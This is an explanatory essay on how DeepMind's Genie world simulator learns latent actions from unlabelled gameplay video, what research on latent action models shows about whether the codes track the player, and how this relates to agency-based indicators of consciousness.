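# Latent Actions in Genie: Does a World Simulator Model the Player, and Does That Count Towards Consciousness?

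## How Genie works and which conditions for consciousness are at issue

Genie is a generative model from Google DeepMind that turns a single picture into a small video game. A person gives it an image and then chooses actions one at a time. After each action, a neural network generates the next frame from the earlier frames and that action. There is no game engine, so nobody has written rules for gravity or stored a map of the level. A model that someone can play in this way is a world simulator.

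In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained the first Genie model on videos of people playing games, with no record of which buttons they pressed. Unusually, the model had to learn a set of controls from the pictures alone. In doing so, it may also have learned something about the players, and the network may contain a model of someone who wants to reach the end of the level and presses buttons to get there. Several theories of consciousness give an important place to agency or to a system's model of itself, so a model of the player might be relevant to them too. To judge whether Genie has such a model and whether it would count towards consciousness, we need to know how Genie works and exactly what the theories require.

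### The training videos and the three networks

Bruce and colleagues collected public videos of 2D platform games, in which a figure runs and jumps through a level seen from the side. They selected videos with suitable keywords in the title and an action word such as "speedrun" or "playthrough" in the title or description, then cut them into 16-second clips at ten frames per second. Many of the resulting 55 million clips were poor, so the team rated 10,000 videos by hand, trained a small classifier on the best and worst, and used it to remove footage with menu screens, streamers' faces and similar clutter. This left 6.8 million clips, or about 30,000 hours, at a resolution of 160 by 90 pixels.

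The search terms favour purposeful play. A speedrun is an attempt to finish a game as fast as possible, and a playthrough normally follows a player from beginning to end. Most of the footage presumably shows people trying to get somewhere, though the data doesn't record where they are going or why.

Three networks learn from the clips:

- The video tokenizer compresses each frame into a grid of tokens, drawn from a stock of 1,024 possible codes, rather as a mosaic renders a picture with a limited range of tiles. (The paper's training totals imply about 920 tokens per frame.)
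- The latent action model compares successive frames and assigns to each step one of just eight codes, which stands for what changed. These codes are the latent actions.
- The dynamics model takes the tokens of past frames together with a latent action and predicts the tokens of the next frame.

The dynamics model has 10.1 billion of Genie's 10.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The latent action model has 300 million and the tokenizer has 200 million.

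The latent action model is used only during training. Bruce and colleagues then discard all of it except the table of eight codes, and the user chooses the codes that the model would otherwise have inferred. The playable simulator therefore lacks the part of Genie that infers actions. If it represents an agent, the representation is almost certainly in the dynamics model, since the tokenizer only translates between pixels and tokens, and a table of eight codes has little room for such a representation.

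### One turn of play

The user supplies a starting image, which can be a photograph, a hand-drawn sketch or the output of an image generator, and the tokenizer converts it into tokens. The user then picks a whole number from 0 to 7. Genie looks up the matching code in its table and feeds that code, a list of 32 numbers, to the dynamics model along with the tokens. The dynamics model fills in the tokens of the next frame over 25 rounds. It samples with some randomness, so the same choice on the same frame can give different results. The tokenizer's decoder then turns the new tokens into pixels, the new frame joins the history, and the user picks another number.

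Suppose the picture shows a figure on a ledge and the user picks code 5. No one gave this code a meaning or a label, so the user has to learn what it does by trying it, as with a button on an unfamiliar controller. It might make the figure jump. Bruce and colleagues found that a code keeps its meaning from one picture to the next, and they show codes for left, right, jump and doing nothing.

Genie's history covers only the last 16 frames, which is 1.6 seconds at the training rate, and Genie generates about one frame per second. The user can take as long as they like between turns, and Genie does nothing until it receives the next number.

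### Players, users and avatars

Imagine that a woman films herself finishing a video game level in 2019. Five years later, an engineer types 5 into a simulator trained on such videos, and a cartoon fox on the screen jumps. The woman is a player, a person whose unseen button presses shaped the training videos. The engineer is a user, who supplies actions to the finished simulator. The fox is the avatar, the character being controlled. Bruce and colleagues also call the user a "player", but a simulator could represent any one of these three without representing the others. It could track where the fox is and how it moves without representing what the woman was trying to do. The engineer may have no goal to represent, since they may be typing numbers at random.

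It also helps to separate three things that a system might learn about action. Take a shower. A policy is a rule that gives the action an agent takes in each situation: if the water is too cold, turn the tap towards hot. A forward model predicts the next observation from the present one and an action: with a quarter turn towards hot, the water will soon be warmer. An inverse model works back from the observations before and after to the action in between: the water was cold and is now warm, so somebody turned the tap. In symbols, where the bar means "given":

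- policy: π(action | now)
- forward model: p(next | now, action)
- inverse model: p(action | now, next)

A system can have one of these without the others. A plumber who knows exactly what each turn of the tap does, but not how hot the bather likes the water, has a forward model without the bather's policy. An inverse model can also infer an action that nobody took. If someone runs cold water in the kitchen and the shower turns hot, an inverse model that has only the temperature to go on will infer that someone turned the shower tap. A change that the controlled agent did not cause is called an exogenous change, and game videos contain many of them, such as patrolling enemies, sliding platforms and drifting clouds.

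Genie's dynamics model is a forward model, and the half of the latent action model that assigns the codes is an inverse model. Genie has no policy, meaning a component that chooses actions, because the user chooses them. When Bruce and colleagues wanted a policy to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, they trained a separate network.

### The later Genies

Google DeepMind's first successor to Genie, *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024), moved from flat platform games to 3D worlds, which a user explores with keyboard and mouse for up to a minute. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) runs in real time, at 24 frames per second, and its worlds stay consistent for a few minutes. Users can navigate these worlds and type instructions that change the weather or add a character. Google later opened Genie 3 to adult subscribers in the United States through a web prototype,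 *Project Genie*.

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the current version, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026. This version adds sound and steering by Google's Gemini models. On 18 November, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) reported its release to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page, a session lasts around a minute, and Gemini interprets the user's prompts and plans events behind the scenes. This planning complicates any verdict on Genie 4, because the system being judged is a simulator combined with a planner.

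The announcements do not explain how the later models got their controls. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues mention "a large-scale video dataset" but give no source for the action labels. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe neither the training data nor the labels, and the Genie 4 product page covers capabilities and limits. DeepMind could have built keyboard control in several ways. It may have recorded real key presses alongside the video. It may have trained an inverse model on a smaller labelled set and used it to label the rest, an approach that Bruce and colleagues describe in an earlier system called VPT. Or it may have learned latent actions first and matched keys to them afterwards. Without evidence that DeepMind used this last method, we can't assume that findings about latent actions in the 2024 Genie apply to its successors.

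DeepMind's researchers have made two remarks about Genie and agents that can both be true, because they concern different kinds of agent. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues write that Genie 2 can model other agents and so predict their behaviour. These are characters that the user does not control, so the simulator has to generate their moves. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal". That agent was SIMA, a DeepMind program that follows written instructions in 3D games and here took the user's place. SIMA supplied its own moves, so Genie 3 only had to generate their consequences.

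### Indicators of consciousness

There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines. A system's behaviour is an unreliable guide, because training can produce a good imitation of human behaviour in a system that works very differently from a human. Genie is an extreme case because it learned from footage of people playing video games. We would therefore expect its avatars to move as if a person were controlling them, whatever its internal workings.

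Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, proposed examining a system's workings instead. They use "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, so a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. They identified the properties that are necessary for consciousness according to each of the leading neuroscientific theories, and restated them in computational terms as a list of 14 indicators. No single indicator settles whether a system is conscious. The theories differ on which indicators are necessary, and according to some theories a particular group of them is jointly sufficient. Butlin and colleagues claim only that a system with more of the indicators is more likely to be conscious. How much more likely depends on how closely the system's functions match those in the theory, and on how good the evidence for the theory is.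 They judged that no AI system existing in 2023 was a strong candidate for consciousness.

A partly changed team, again led by Butlin and Long, set out the method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), which appeared in a 2026 issue of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The paper presents the indicators as a way to inform one's credence that a particular system is conscious. The formulations below are from 2023.

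The 2023 method rests on computational functionalism, the thesis that a system is conscious if and only if it carries out the right sort of computation. On this view, consciousness depends on the algorithm, meaning the internal states a system can be in and how it moves between them. Whether neurons or silicon chips run the algorithm does not matter in itself. Two systems can turn the same inputs into the same outputs by different algorithms, so one might be conscious while the other is not. Even a perfect match between Genie's frames and those of a real game would therefore not settle whether Genie is conscious. One would also have to know what the dynamics model represents while producing the frames, and how it uses those representations.

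Many people reject computational functionalism, some because they think consciousness needs a feature of living organisms that no program can supply. Integrated information theory, as usually stated, makes consciousness depend on the physical components, so a computer running the brain's own algorithm could still lack it. Butlin and colleagues leave that theory out for this reason. They find computational functionalism plausible, and cite David Chalmers's argument that if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, the person would go on behaving as before, which makes a drastic change in experience hard to believe. But they adopt it mainly for a practical reason. If it is true, studying how an AI system works can reveal something about whether it is conscious. Otherwise, there is no guarantee that the indicators mean anything outside the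 human brain, and any conclusion about Genie that relies on them would be unsupported.

### The four conditions that involve agency or a model of oneself

Four of the 14 indicators bear on agents and self-models. The others concern matters such as whether information is available throughout a system.

- AE-1, the agency condition, requires "learning from feedback and selecting outputs so as to pursue goals". It has particular force where the system shows "flexible responsiveness to competing goals", as when a hungry animal weighs food against danger. Butlin and colleagues include it partly because many theories of consciousness refer to agency.
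- AE-2, the embodiment condition, requires "modeling output-input contingencies, including some systematic effects", and the use of this model "in perception or control". An output-input contingency is a way in which what a system senses depends on what it does: turn your head to the left and the scene shifts to the right. A virtual body may be enough, and one of Butlin and colleagues' case studies is a system that controls a simulated rodent.
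- HOT-3 comes from a higher-order theory, one on which a mental state is conscious only if the mind in some way monitors that state. In the version at issue, a perception is conscious when an internal monitor marks it as reliable and not as noise. HOT-3 requires "agency guided by a general belief-formation and action selection system", and a strong tendency to revise beliefs as the monitor's output changes. The thought is that marking a perception as real amounts to relying on it when deciding what to do, and only an agent can do that.
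- AST-1 comes from attention schema theory and requires "a predictive model representing and enabling control over the current state of attention". On this theory the brain keeps a simplified model of what it is attending to, as it keeps one of the body's position, and uses it to steer attention. Genie's networks do contain components that engineers call attention layers, but these are a method of weighting inputs, and Butlin and colleagues note that such layers have no built-in model of their own operation.

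None of the four conditions requires a model of an agent as such. AE-1 and HOT-3 require the system to be an agent, while AE-2 and AST-1 require it to model its own outputs and its own attention, respectively. Merker's midbrain theory, which Butlin and colleagues also discuss, comes closer. It holds that subjective experience arises from a single model of the agent in its surroundings, weighted by the agent's current needs. Butlin and colleagues treat the theory as further support for the agency and embodiment conditions and do not derive a separate indicator from it. In Merker's theory, the agent in the model is the animal whose brain maintains it, whereas any agent that Genie represents would apparently be something other than Genie, such as a player in old recorded gameplay or a fox whose jumps the user controls.

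The first remaining question is whether the finished simulator represents an agent at all, or has only learned how pictures typically change in response to a code. The second is whether representing an agent would be enough to satisfy AE-1, AE-2, HOT-3 or AST-1.

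## What a latent action is and how it is inferred

Genie's training videos came with no record of the buttons players pressed, so its latent action model supplies eight codes to use in place of the missing button presses. If these codes stand for what the players did, the dynamics model learned from something close to a record of human choices. But the codes may instead stand for whatever changed on the screen, which may have little to do with the players.

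### How Genie learns its codes

Suppose a clip shows a fox standing on a ledge in one frame and a few pixels above it in the next. The encoder, an inverse model, takes all the frames so far and the next one, and outputs a list of 32 numbers. Vector quantization replaces this list with the closest of eight stored lists, called codes, which make up the codebook. The decoder, a forward model, then predicts the next frame using only the earlier frames and the codes.

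Training adjusts the encoder, codebook and decoder together, so that the predicted frame comes out as close as possible to the real one. Bruce and colleagues use the objective of the VQ-VAE, a standard kind of network with a codebook. Its core is a prediction error, which Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act Without Actions*, write as a squared distance for LAPO, a closely related method:

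- code = inverse model(past frames, next frame)
- prediction = forward model(past frames, code)
- loss = ‖prediction − next frame‖²

The double bars mean subtracting the two images pixel by pixel, squaring the differences and adding them up. A VQ-VAE also has terms that keep the encoder's outputs near the codebook entries.

The small codebook prevents the encoder from simply passing the next frame to the decoder, which would bring the loss close to zero without either learning anything about actions. One choice among eight carries at most three bits, while the next frame, at about 920 tokens of ten bits each, takes around 9,200. Three bits reduce the loss most when they supply something important that the decoder could not have worked out from the past. In a game where nothing happens by chance, the obvious candidate is the button the player pressed. Schmidt and Jiang therefore expected heavy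 compression to push the codes towards the true actions. Bruce's team also kept the codebook small so that a person could play with the codes.

Genie's tokenizer trains first. The latent action model and the dynamics model then train at the same time, and the dynamics model receives the codes with "gradients stopped". Training sends error signals backwards through a network to adjust its parameters, and the stop keeps the dynamics model's errors from reaching the latent action model. Because only the decoder's errors shape the codes, the dynamics model has to use categories that suit a much smaller network, and nothing it learns about players can change what a code means.

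Bruce and colleagues discard the encoder after training, so the finished simulator can show a jump when the user picks code 5, but it has no component that takes a recording of a jump and outputs 5. Someone could still estimate the code by running the dynamics model eight times on the same frames, once with each code, and checking which prediction came closest to what really happened. Genie does not do this during play.

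### From ILPO to LAPO to Genie

An earlier method, ILPO ("imitating latent policies from observation"), did choose its codes by such a comparison. Ashley Edwards, later one of Genie's lead authors, published it with colleagues in 2019. ILPO trained a forward model together with a latent policy, a network that takes only the present frame as input and gives each code a probability. It had no inverse model. At every update, ILPO found the code that gave the prediction closest to the real next frame and trained the forward model on that code alone.

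The weakness of this scheme, according to Schmidt and Jiang, is that a code slightly ahead gets more training and is then selected more often, until only a few codes remain in use. When they ran ILPO on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically, its policy collapsed in several of them. LAPO replaces the policy with an inverse model, so training only has to account for the transition that occurred. Genie follows LAPO here, which matters for whether it models players. Its encoder infers the code after the transition, so its latent action model, unlike an ILPO system, contains no explicit estimate of which code the player would choose in a given frame.

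LAPO's latent actions can be compared with the true actions, because its training videos came from a program that recorded them. Schmidt and Jiang used about 8 million frames and looked at how the latent actions grouped before quantization. The groups matched the true actions well in seven games, including Maze and BigFish, but were more fragmented in five others, including CoinRun, Jumper and Ninja. Those five games show only the part of the level around the character, so each movement brings new scenery into view. The forward model cannot predict scenery that has never been on screen, so the latent action has to encode some of it. Platform games commonly scroll in this way, so Genie's latent actions probably had the same problem.

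Even in BigFish, one of the tidier cases, each true action corresponded to four separate groups of latent actions, probably because the same move has different effects in different situations. Quantization made the groupings simpler because it forces the encoder to reuse a few codes in every situation.

### What Genie's codes control

Genie's codes keep their meaning from one picture to the next. Bruce and colleagues got a similar result with a separate, smaller model trained on videos of robot arms. From each of three starting frames, repeating one code five times moved the arm down, repeating another moved it up, and repeating a third moved it left. The evidence for consistency is mostly example frames like these, and an imitation test in CoinRun that has more to do with players' habits than with consistency.

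For a numerical measure of control, they compare two versions of a clip. Genie generates one version with the codes that the encoder inferred from the real video, and the other with random codes. PSNR, a standard measure of how closely two images match, is then computed for each version against the real frame:

ΔPSNR = PSNR(real frame, frame from inferred codes) − PSNR(real frame, frame from random codes)

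The result is in decibels, and a higher value means the choice of codes makes more difference. Bruce's team report it for the fourth frame. On platform games, a model with an encoder that used raw pixels scored 1.91, while one with an encoder that used the tokenizer's output scored 1.33. Random codes therefore raised the frame's squared error by about 55% in the pixel version and about 36% in the token version. The pixel version also scored higher on robot videos, 2.07 against 1.65. The token version produced slightly better-looking platform games, but the team chose pixels because control mattered more. They suspect that the tokenizer loses some information about movement. All these figures come from models with at most 2.5 billion parameters, not from the full-sized Genie.

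ΔPSNR does not measure whose movement the codes affect. The score could be just as high if the eight codes steered an enemy and had no effect on the fox. The example frames are better evidence on this point, since they show the avatar moving.

### An action or a change

Even a perfectly consistent code labels a change in the picture rather than a button press. Schmidt and Jiang list this among LAPO's limitations: it models an action's visible effect, so if the effect is delayed, the latent action is too. In platform games, the button pressed often doesn't match what happens on screen. A player who holds "right" against a wall typically produces the same frames as one who has put the controller down. An enemy that knocks the fox backwards produces much the same frames as a player who pressed "left". The encoder receives only the frames, so we should expect it to assign the same code to both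 cases in each pair.

Each of Genie's codes also covers only a tenth of a second of video. Kim, Pinto and Kim (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* that existing latent actions tend to capture brief movements and miss skills that take longer. They add a network that groups latent actions into such skills, which Genie lacks. A Genie code might represent leaving the ground, but it is unlikely to represent trying to cross a gap.

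A more serious problem is that the change might not involve the avatar at all. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, studied this with a version of the latent action model simple enough to solve on paper. They treat a frame as a list of numbers o, and assume that the next frame is

o′ = o + q + ε

where q is the change that the controlled agent caused and ε is the exogenous change, including anything that other agents did. In place of deep networks, the inverse and forward models are linear, meaning that they only take weighted sums:

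- inverse model: z = Co + Do′
- forward model: ô′ = Ao + Bz

Here z is the code, ô′ is the predicted frame, and A, B, C and D are tables of weights that training adjusts. Substituting one equation into the other gives the prediction error:

ô′ − o′ = (A + BC + BD − I)o + (BD − I)(q + ε)

The table I leaves its input unchanged. If the changes are uncorrelated with the current frame, the best A makes the first bracket zero, and the loss is then the average of ‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖². The code is much shorter than a frame, so BD can preserve only a few directions of change. Principal component analysis finds the best ones by keeping the directions along which the data vary most and dropping the rest. The player's effect q and everything else ε enter the loss only as a sum, so the loss does not depend on which part the player caused.

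Suppose the code is a single number, and the player's fox and another character move independently and affect different pixels. If the fox's effect has variance 1 and the other character's has variance 4, the total is 5. A code that tracks the other character accounts for 4/5, or 80%, of the variation, while one that tracks the fox accounts for 20%, so training settles on the other character. If the other character's effect instead has variance 0.25, the total is 1.25, and a code that tracks the fox accounts for 1/1.25, which is again 80%. The learned code explains the same share of the variation in both cases, so that percentage alone is not enough to determine whether the code tracks the player.

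Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with the same variances, giving the player and the other agents eight dimensions of action each. When the other agents' effect was weaker than the player's, the code captured the player's actions first, and a code of eight numbers worked best. When it was stronger, the code captured the other agents' actions first, so a code of any length included them. Unstructured noise, such as camera sensor grain, did little harm even at half the strength of the signal, so the threat comes from organized movement like that of other characters.

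The analysis covers continuous codes, and Zhang's team leave quantized codes for later work, but a small quantized case is easy to check by hand. Suppose a fox steps one unit left or right and an enemy steps two units up or down, each decided by a separate coin toss. The variances are again 1 and 4. With only two codes, it is best to record the enemy's direction, which leaves an average squared error of 1, whereas recording the fox's direction would leave 4. With four codes, every combination can have its own, but then each code means something like "fox left, enemy up", and a user who picks it gets both movements. Genie's eight codes are too few for every combination of a player's moves and other events, so the latent action model has to merge or ignore some of them.

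Genie's codes can capture the player's actions more easily in platform games than in this example. The decoder has the earlier frames, so it can predict an enemy on a regular patrol or a cloud drifting at constant speed without the code. Exogenous change therefore competes with the player's actions for the three bits only when it is hard to predict. (Predictable behaviour by the player also needs no code, which affects where Genie stores information about players.) The camera helps too, because it usually follows the avatar. When the fox runs right, the whole background slides left, so the player's choice changes far more of the picture than an enemy's does. This is probably a large part of why Genie's codes control the avatar. If so, they do it because of how platform games look on screen, and the network need not have identified the player.

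### Leakage from the next frame

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why exogenous change can enter the code. It extends the linear analysis by dividing the underlying state of the world into two parts. One belongs to the agent and depends on its actions, and the other is exogenous and evolves by itself. The forward model has to reproduce the whole next frame, including the new exogenous state, but only the inverse model has access to that frame. Any new information about the exogenous state therefore has to pass through the code. Lee and colleagues prove that, if the exogenous part varies enough, every solution with the lowest possible loss has a code that contains some of this information. More data or longer training would not remove the leakage, since even a perfectly trained model would have it.

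They tested for leakage in LAPA, a latent action model for robotics that also uses discrete codes. Their data contained pairs of clips in which two different-looking robots make the same movement, one filmed and the other simulated and edited into the scene. They gave the inverse model a frame with robot A followed by a frame with robot B, then passed the resulting code to the forward model along with the frame of robot A. If the code held only the movement, the prediction would show robot A in its new position, but it looked more like robot B. Compared with an ordinary prediction, the match with the correct robot A frame fell by 7.3 decibels, or more than five times the squared error. The match with the robot B frame was only 1.9 decibels worse than when the model received robot B throughout.

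Genie's three bits per step are enough to select one of eight alternatives that the decoder has already learned to draw, but too few to encode an image. One code might represent an event such as an enemy appearing at the edge of the screen.

Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, seem at first to have found the opposite. They trained latent action models on a large collection of ordinary online videos, then spliced the end of one video onto the start of another. If the latent action encoded the entire next frame, the forward model could still predict the frame after the cut. But the prediction error at least doubled in every model they tested, and they concluded that none of them was copying the next frame.

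The two results are compatible because Garrido's test requires the code to convey a completely new scene, while Lee's test changes only the robot's appearance. A code can leak too little information for the first test but enough for the second, and Garrido and colleagues saw traces of the new scene in their predictions. Garrido's models also predict the output of a pretrained vision network instead of raw pixels. According to Lee and colleagues, this should reduce leakage if that output responds less to the surroundings. Genie's latent action model works directly on pixels.

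### Movement at a place

The everyday videos have no standard avatar. Some show people dancing, others a car entering the frame or a hand on a guitar. Discrete codes captured this variety poorly. When a man walked into a room, models with continuous codes reproduced his entrance, though not the exact colour of his shirt, while the discrete version produced something closer to a blob. Discrete codes did well on simpler robot and navigation data, so Genie's eight codes may work partly because platform games involve a limited range of actions.

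Garrido and colleagues then took codes from one video and applied them to another. Codes from a man walking left, applied to a ball in flight, made the ball stop and move left. When they applied a walking movement to a video of two people, only the person closest to the original walker's position in the picture began to move. The codes seem to specify a movement and a place relative to the camera, regardless of whether a person or a ball is there. Garrido's team attributes this to the videos having no body in common.

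Nearly all of Genie's videos do have an avatar in common, often near the middle of the screen. This makes its codes hard to interpret, because "the avatar moves left" and "whatever is near the middle moves left" would fit most of the training clips equally well. One could try to separate these interpretations by starting Genie from a picture with two similar figures, only one of them central, and seeing which responds to the codes. If only the central figure responds, however the two are drawn, the codes are more like Garrido's than like instructions to a character.

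### When the true actions can be recovered

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, proves that unaided inference with a version of LAPO's objective can still recover the true actions under certain conditions. "Recover" here means that each action receives the same code in every situation and that no two actions share a code. Which code goes with which action is arbitrary, as it is in Genie.

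A low loss does not guarantee this. Code 1 could mean "left" in one situation and "right" in another, and as long as the forward model had learned the switch, its predictions would be just as good. If a player always did the same thing in the same situation, the forward model could predict the next frame from the present one and the code could be empty. To rule out such cases, Lachapelle adds a term that pushes the encoder to commit to a single code, and assumes that there are at least as many codes as actions. He also assumes that the present frame and the action completely determine the next frame, and imposes four conditions:

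- For each action, a small difference in the present frame makes only a small difference to the next one.
- Different actions always lead to different next frames.
- The situations in which players take a given action form one connected region, so that one can pass gradually from any of them to any other.
- For any two actions, there are situations in which players sometimes take one and sometimes the other.

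These conditions help in two ways. The code for jumping cannot switch abruptly as one moves gradually through the situations in which players jump, so it stays the same in all of them. In a situation where players sometimes jump and sometimes run, the two actions lead to different next frames, so the forward model needs different codes to predict both. Since each action keeps its code everywhere, jumping and running have different codes everywhere.

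Genie's training data break several of these assumptions. Holding "right" against a wall can look exactly like doing nothing. A tiny difference in position can decide whether the avatar dies, which may restart the level. Many games allow more than eight combinations of buttons, and many have enemies that move unpredictably. Lachapelle also conjectures that vector quantization, which Genie uses, can allow the abrupt switches that his proof excludes. His conditions are sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so Genie could still have recovered many of the true actions, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it did. The theorem also assumes that a single agent's actions explain every change, so it doesn't address how to tell which changes the player caused.

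### Telling the model where the agent is

Researchers who want latent actions for robots have run into this problem repeatedly, because real videos are full of irrelevant movement. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested LAPO on simulated bodies that run, hop or walk in front of moving background videos, while the camera shakes and the colours change. They found that LAPO's codes contained little information about the true actions. They suggest that a tight bottleneck can even make this worse, because compression favours the background if it explains the frames more easily than the agent does.

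They then built an improved version, LAOM, whose codes made the true actions much easier to recover. Part of the improvement came from lengthening the code from 128 numbers to 8,192, which made room for the agent's actions along with everything else. But programs that learned to act from these codes still performed poorly. The largest gain came from supplying the true actions for about 2.5% of the data and training the codes to predict them. This raised performance by a factor of 4.2 on average, to 44% of what a program achieved by learning from the true actions for the entire dataset. In the linear simulations by Zhang and colleagues, labels for 1% of the data were enough to make the code represent the player instead of the other agents.

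*Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MaskLAM, which learns its codes without action labels. It uses an existing segmentation model, a network that traces the outlines of objects, to mark the agent's pixels. Only errors inside the agent's outline count towards the loss, so encoding the background does not reduce it. Compared with LAPO, MaskLAM cut the error in reading off the true actions by a factor of up to 3.51 and raised the final score by a factor of up to 4.97. Those best results used perfect outlines from the simulator. In controlling the simulated bodies, outlines from the segmentation model gave 36% of an expert's score, compared with 38% for perfect outlines and 8% for LAPO.

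The segmentation model still needs a box in the first frame marking the object to trace, and this box determines which character counts as the agent. Fechner and colleagues note that different masks could in principle extract separate streams of actions from the same video. Drawing the box around the enemy instead of the fox, for example, would give the enemy's actions.

A more recent method needs neither labels nor boxes. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each frame to a short summary, trained so that it can be matched to its own frame among others from nearby moments in the same video. The agent's posture is more useful for this task than its colours or the scenery, because posture keeps changing while the others stay the same from one moment to the next. The inverse and forward models then work with these summaries instead of the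 full frames.

Xie and colleagues compared their method, Agent-State LAM, with the others on the simulated bodies. In the table below, the action error is the error of a linear formula that predicts the true actions from the codes, measured on a one-legged hopping body. The last column shows how much of the code's response to movement was due to the background instead of the agent, averaged over four bodies.

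| Method | Information about the agent | Action error | Background's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | none | 16.55 | 76% |
| LAOM | none | 2.70 | 40% |
| LAOM with labels | 128,000 true actions | 0.78 | 25% |
| MaskLAM | outline of the agent | 2.41 | 19% |
| Agent-State LAM | none | 1.14 | 9% |

Agent-State LAM is the best evidence that inference can succeed without anyone pointing out the agent. However, it assumes that the agent is the thing whose posture changes most distinctively over time. This is reasonable for a single robot or simulated body. In a platform game, an enemy with an animated walk also changes posture, and nothing obvious in the training task favours the fox over the enemy.

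Unaided inference can recover a player's actions when the player causes most of the unpredictable change on the screen. When something else causes more of it, the codes tend to follow that instead, unless labels, a mask or a suitable assumption prevents it. Genie used no labels or masks, but the choice of videos helped. Bruce and colleagues restricted them to a genre in which the camera tends to follow the avatar, and their filter removed footage with streamers' faces. A streamer's face moves in ways that have little to do with the buttons, so filtering it out partly serves the purpose of a mask. The people who chose the videos knew what a player was, and their choices made it possible for the codes to follow the player without the network needing a concept of one.

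## What the simulator keeps of the player's habits

At best, Genie's codes record what the players did in each tenth of a second. Players also have habits, such as running to the right, jumping at gaps and avoiding spikes. Genie's design leaves these to the user, so the simulator only has to show what follows from each choice. But a network trained on 30,000 hours of purposeful play could have learned the habits too. The simulator would then contain part of the players' policy, even though no component is designed to choose actions.

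### The policy and the dynamics

Imagine a clip in which the fox runs towards a gap, and a network has to predict the next frame. The answer depends on what the player will do and on what will happen if they do it:

p(next | past) = Σₐ π(a | past) × p(next | past, a)

The sign Σₐ means a sum over the possible actions. Each term is the probability that the player takes an action multiplied by the probability that the action leads to the given next frame. The first probability is the player's policy, and the second is the forward model, also called the dynamics.

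Players at this gap might jump 99% of the time and otherwise run on, with a jump always putting the fox in the air and running on always making it fall. Someone who doesn't know the action should then expect the fox to be in the air with 99% probability and falling with 1%. They should expect the same if every player jumped and 1% of jumps failed. Video without actions therefore doesn't show how much of the result is due to the policy and how much to the dynamics.

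A plain video generator receives no actions, so to get the whole sum right it needs some substitute for both factors, the probability of each action and the probability of the next frame given that action. Genie's dynamics model receives an action code at every step of its training, so it only has to learn the second factor. During play, the user supplies the first by choosing the actions.

### A video generator that plays Minecraft

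Sora, a model that makes videos from written descriptions, can generate gameplay without anyone supplying the player's actions. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) reports that Sora can "control the player in Minecraft with a basic policy" while also rendering the game world. Mentioning Minecraft, a game about exploring and building with blocks, in the caption is enough to produce such a video. Sora uses no keyboard input or running copy of the game, so the same network generates both the player's moves and the landscape.

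OpenAI supports the claim with sample clips and does not measure how well Sora plays. But some version of the claim must be true of any model that generates convincing gameplay video, because the character has to turn, stop and dig at plausible moments. This does not show that Sora has a distinct part that chooses the moves.

A forum post titled *OpenAI's Sora is an agent* suggests a way to extract the policy. An experimenter would add a picture of a keyboard, whose keys turn black when pressed, to a second of real Minecraft footage and have Sora continue the video for a tenth of a second. The experimenter would then press the blackened keys in the real game and repeat the process. One commenter proposed a method without the keyboard picture. Sora would generate the next frame once with no action specified and once for each possible action, described in the prompt. The action whose frame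 came closest to the one generated with no action specified would be the imitated player's choice. ILPO used much the same comparison to choose its codes. The people in the discussion had no access to Sora, so they tested neither method. Another commenter pointed out that a person can watch a speedrun with every key press visible and still fail to repeat it.

The commenter's method would work only if the video changed correctly with each commanded action. Genie also depends on this, and the players' habits can interfere with it.

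### How habits enter the forward model

If players pressed buttons at random, there would be no habits to learn. Zhang and colleagues extended their linear analysis to players whose actions depend on what is on the screen. In the earlier version, the next frame was o′ = o + q + ε, where q was the player's effect and ε was everything else. Now let the player's action be

a = Πo + s

Here Π is a table of weights that turns the present frame into the habitual action, and s is the part of the action that the frame does not predict. If a further table X turns actions into their effects on the picture, then q = XΠo + Xs, and the next frame is

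o′ = (o + XΠo) + Xs + ε

Everything in the brackets depends only on the present frame, so the forward model can produce it without the code. The code is needed only for Xs + ε. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the forward model can absorb the effects of the players' predictable behaviour, while the code conveys the rest. In their simulations, the more deterministic the policy was, the less information the codes contained about the actions. They recommend training on more random behaviour where possible, and warn that recordings of experts may not be enough.

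Even in the linear model, the forward model need not absorb the player's habits. If the code has room for the whole action, the loss is the same whether or not the habitual part passes through it. If the code is too small for the whole action, it helps to leave out whatever the forward model can predict without it.

Players' habits also make it harder for the code to track the right character. In the earlier example, the fox's effect had variance 1 and another character's had variance 0.25, so a single-number code tracked the fox. Suppose the present frame predicts 90% of the variance in the fox's movement and none of the other character's. The unpredictable variance is then 0.1 for the fox and 0.25 for the other character, so the best single-number code tracks the other character. A user of this simulator would control that character, while the fox moved as players usually made it move.

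The jump at the gap shows how little information a habitual choice can contain. When players jump 99% of the time, their choice carries

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 ≈ 0.08 bits

The choice to jump at a gap uses less than 3% of a code's three-bit capacity, while a fair coin toss carries one bit. A forward model that has learned that characters jump at gaps will be wrong at one gap in a hundred if it ignores the code. If an enemy on the same screen turns left or right at random, a forward model without information about the turn will be wrong half the time. When there are not enough codes for everything, the jump is one of the things that can be left out with the least added error.

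Genie's codes may still mark predictable jumps, such as a jump over a gap, because the same eight codes have to serve in every situation. Players also jump at unpredictable moments, and a code is needed for those jumps. Once code 5 stands for them, the encoder will probably output it for a jump over a gap as well.

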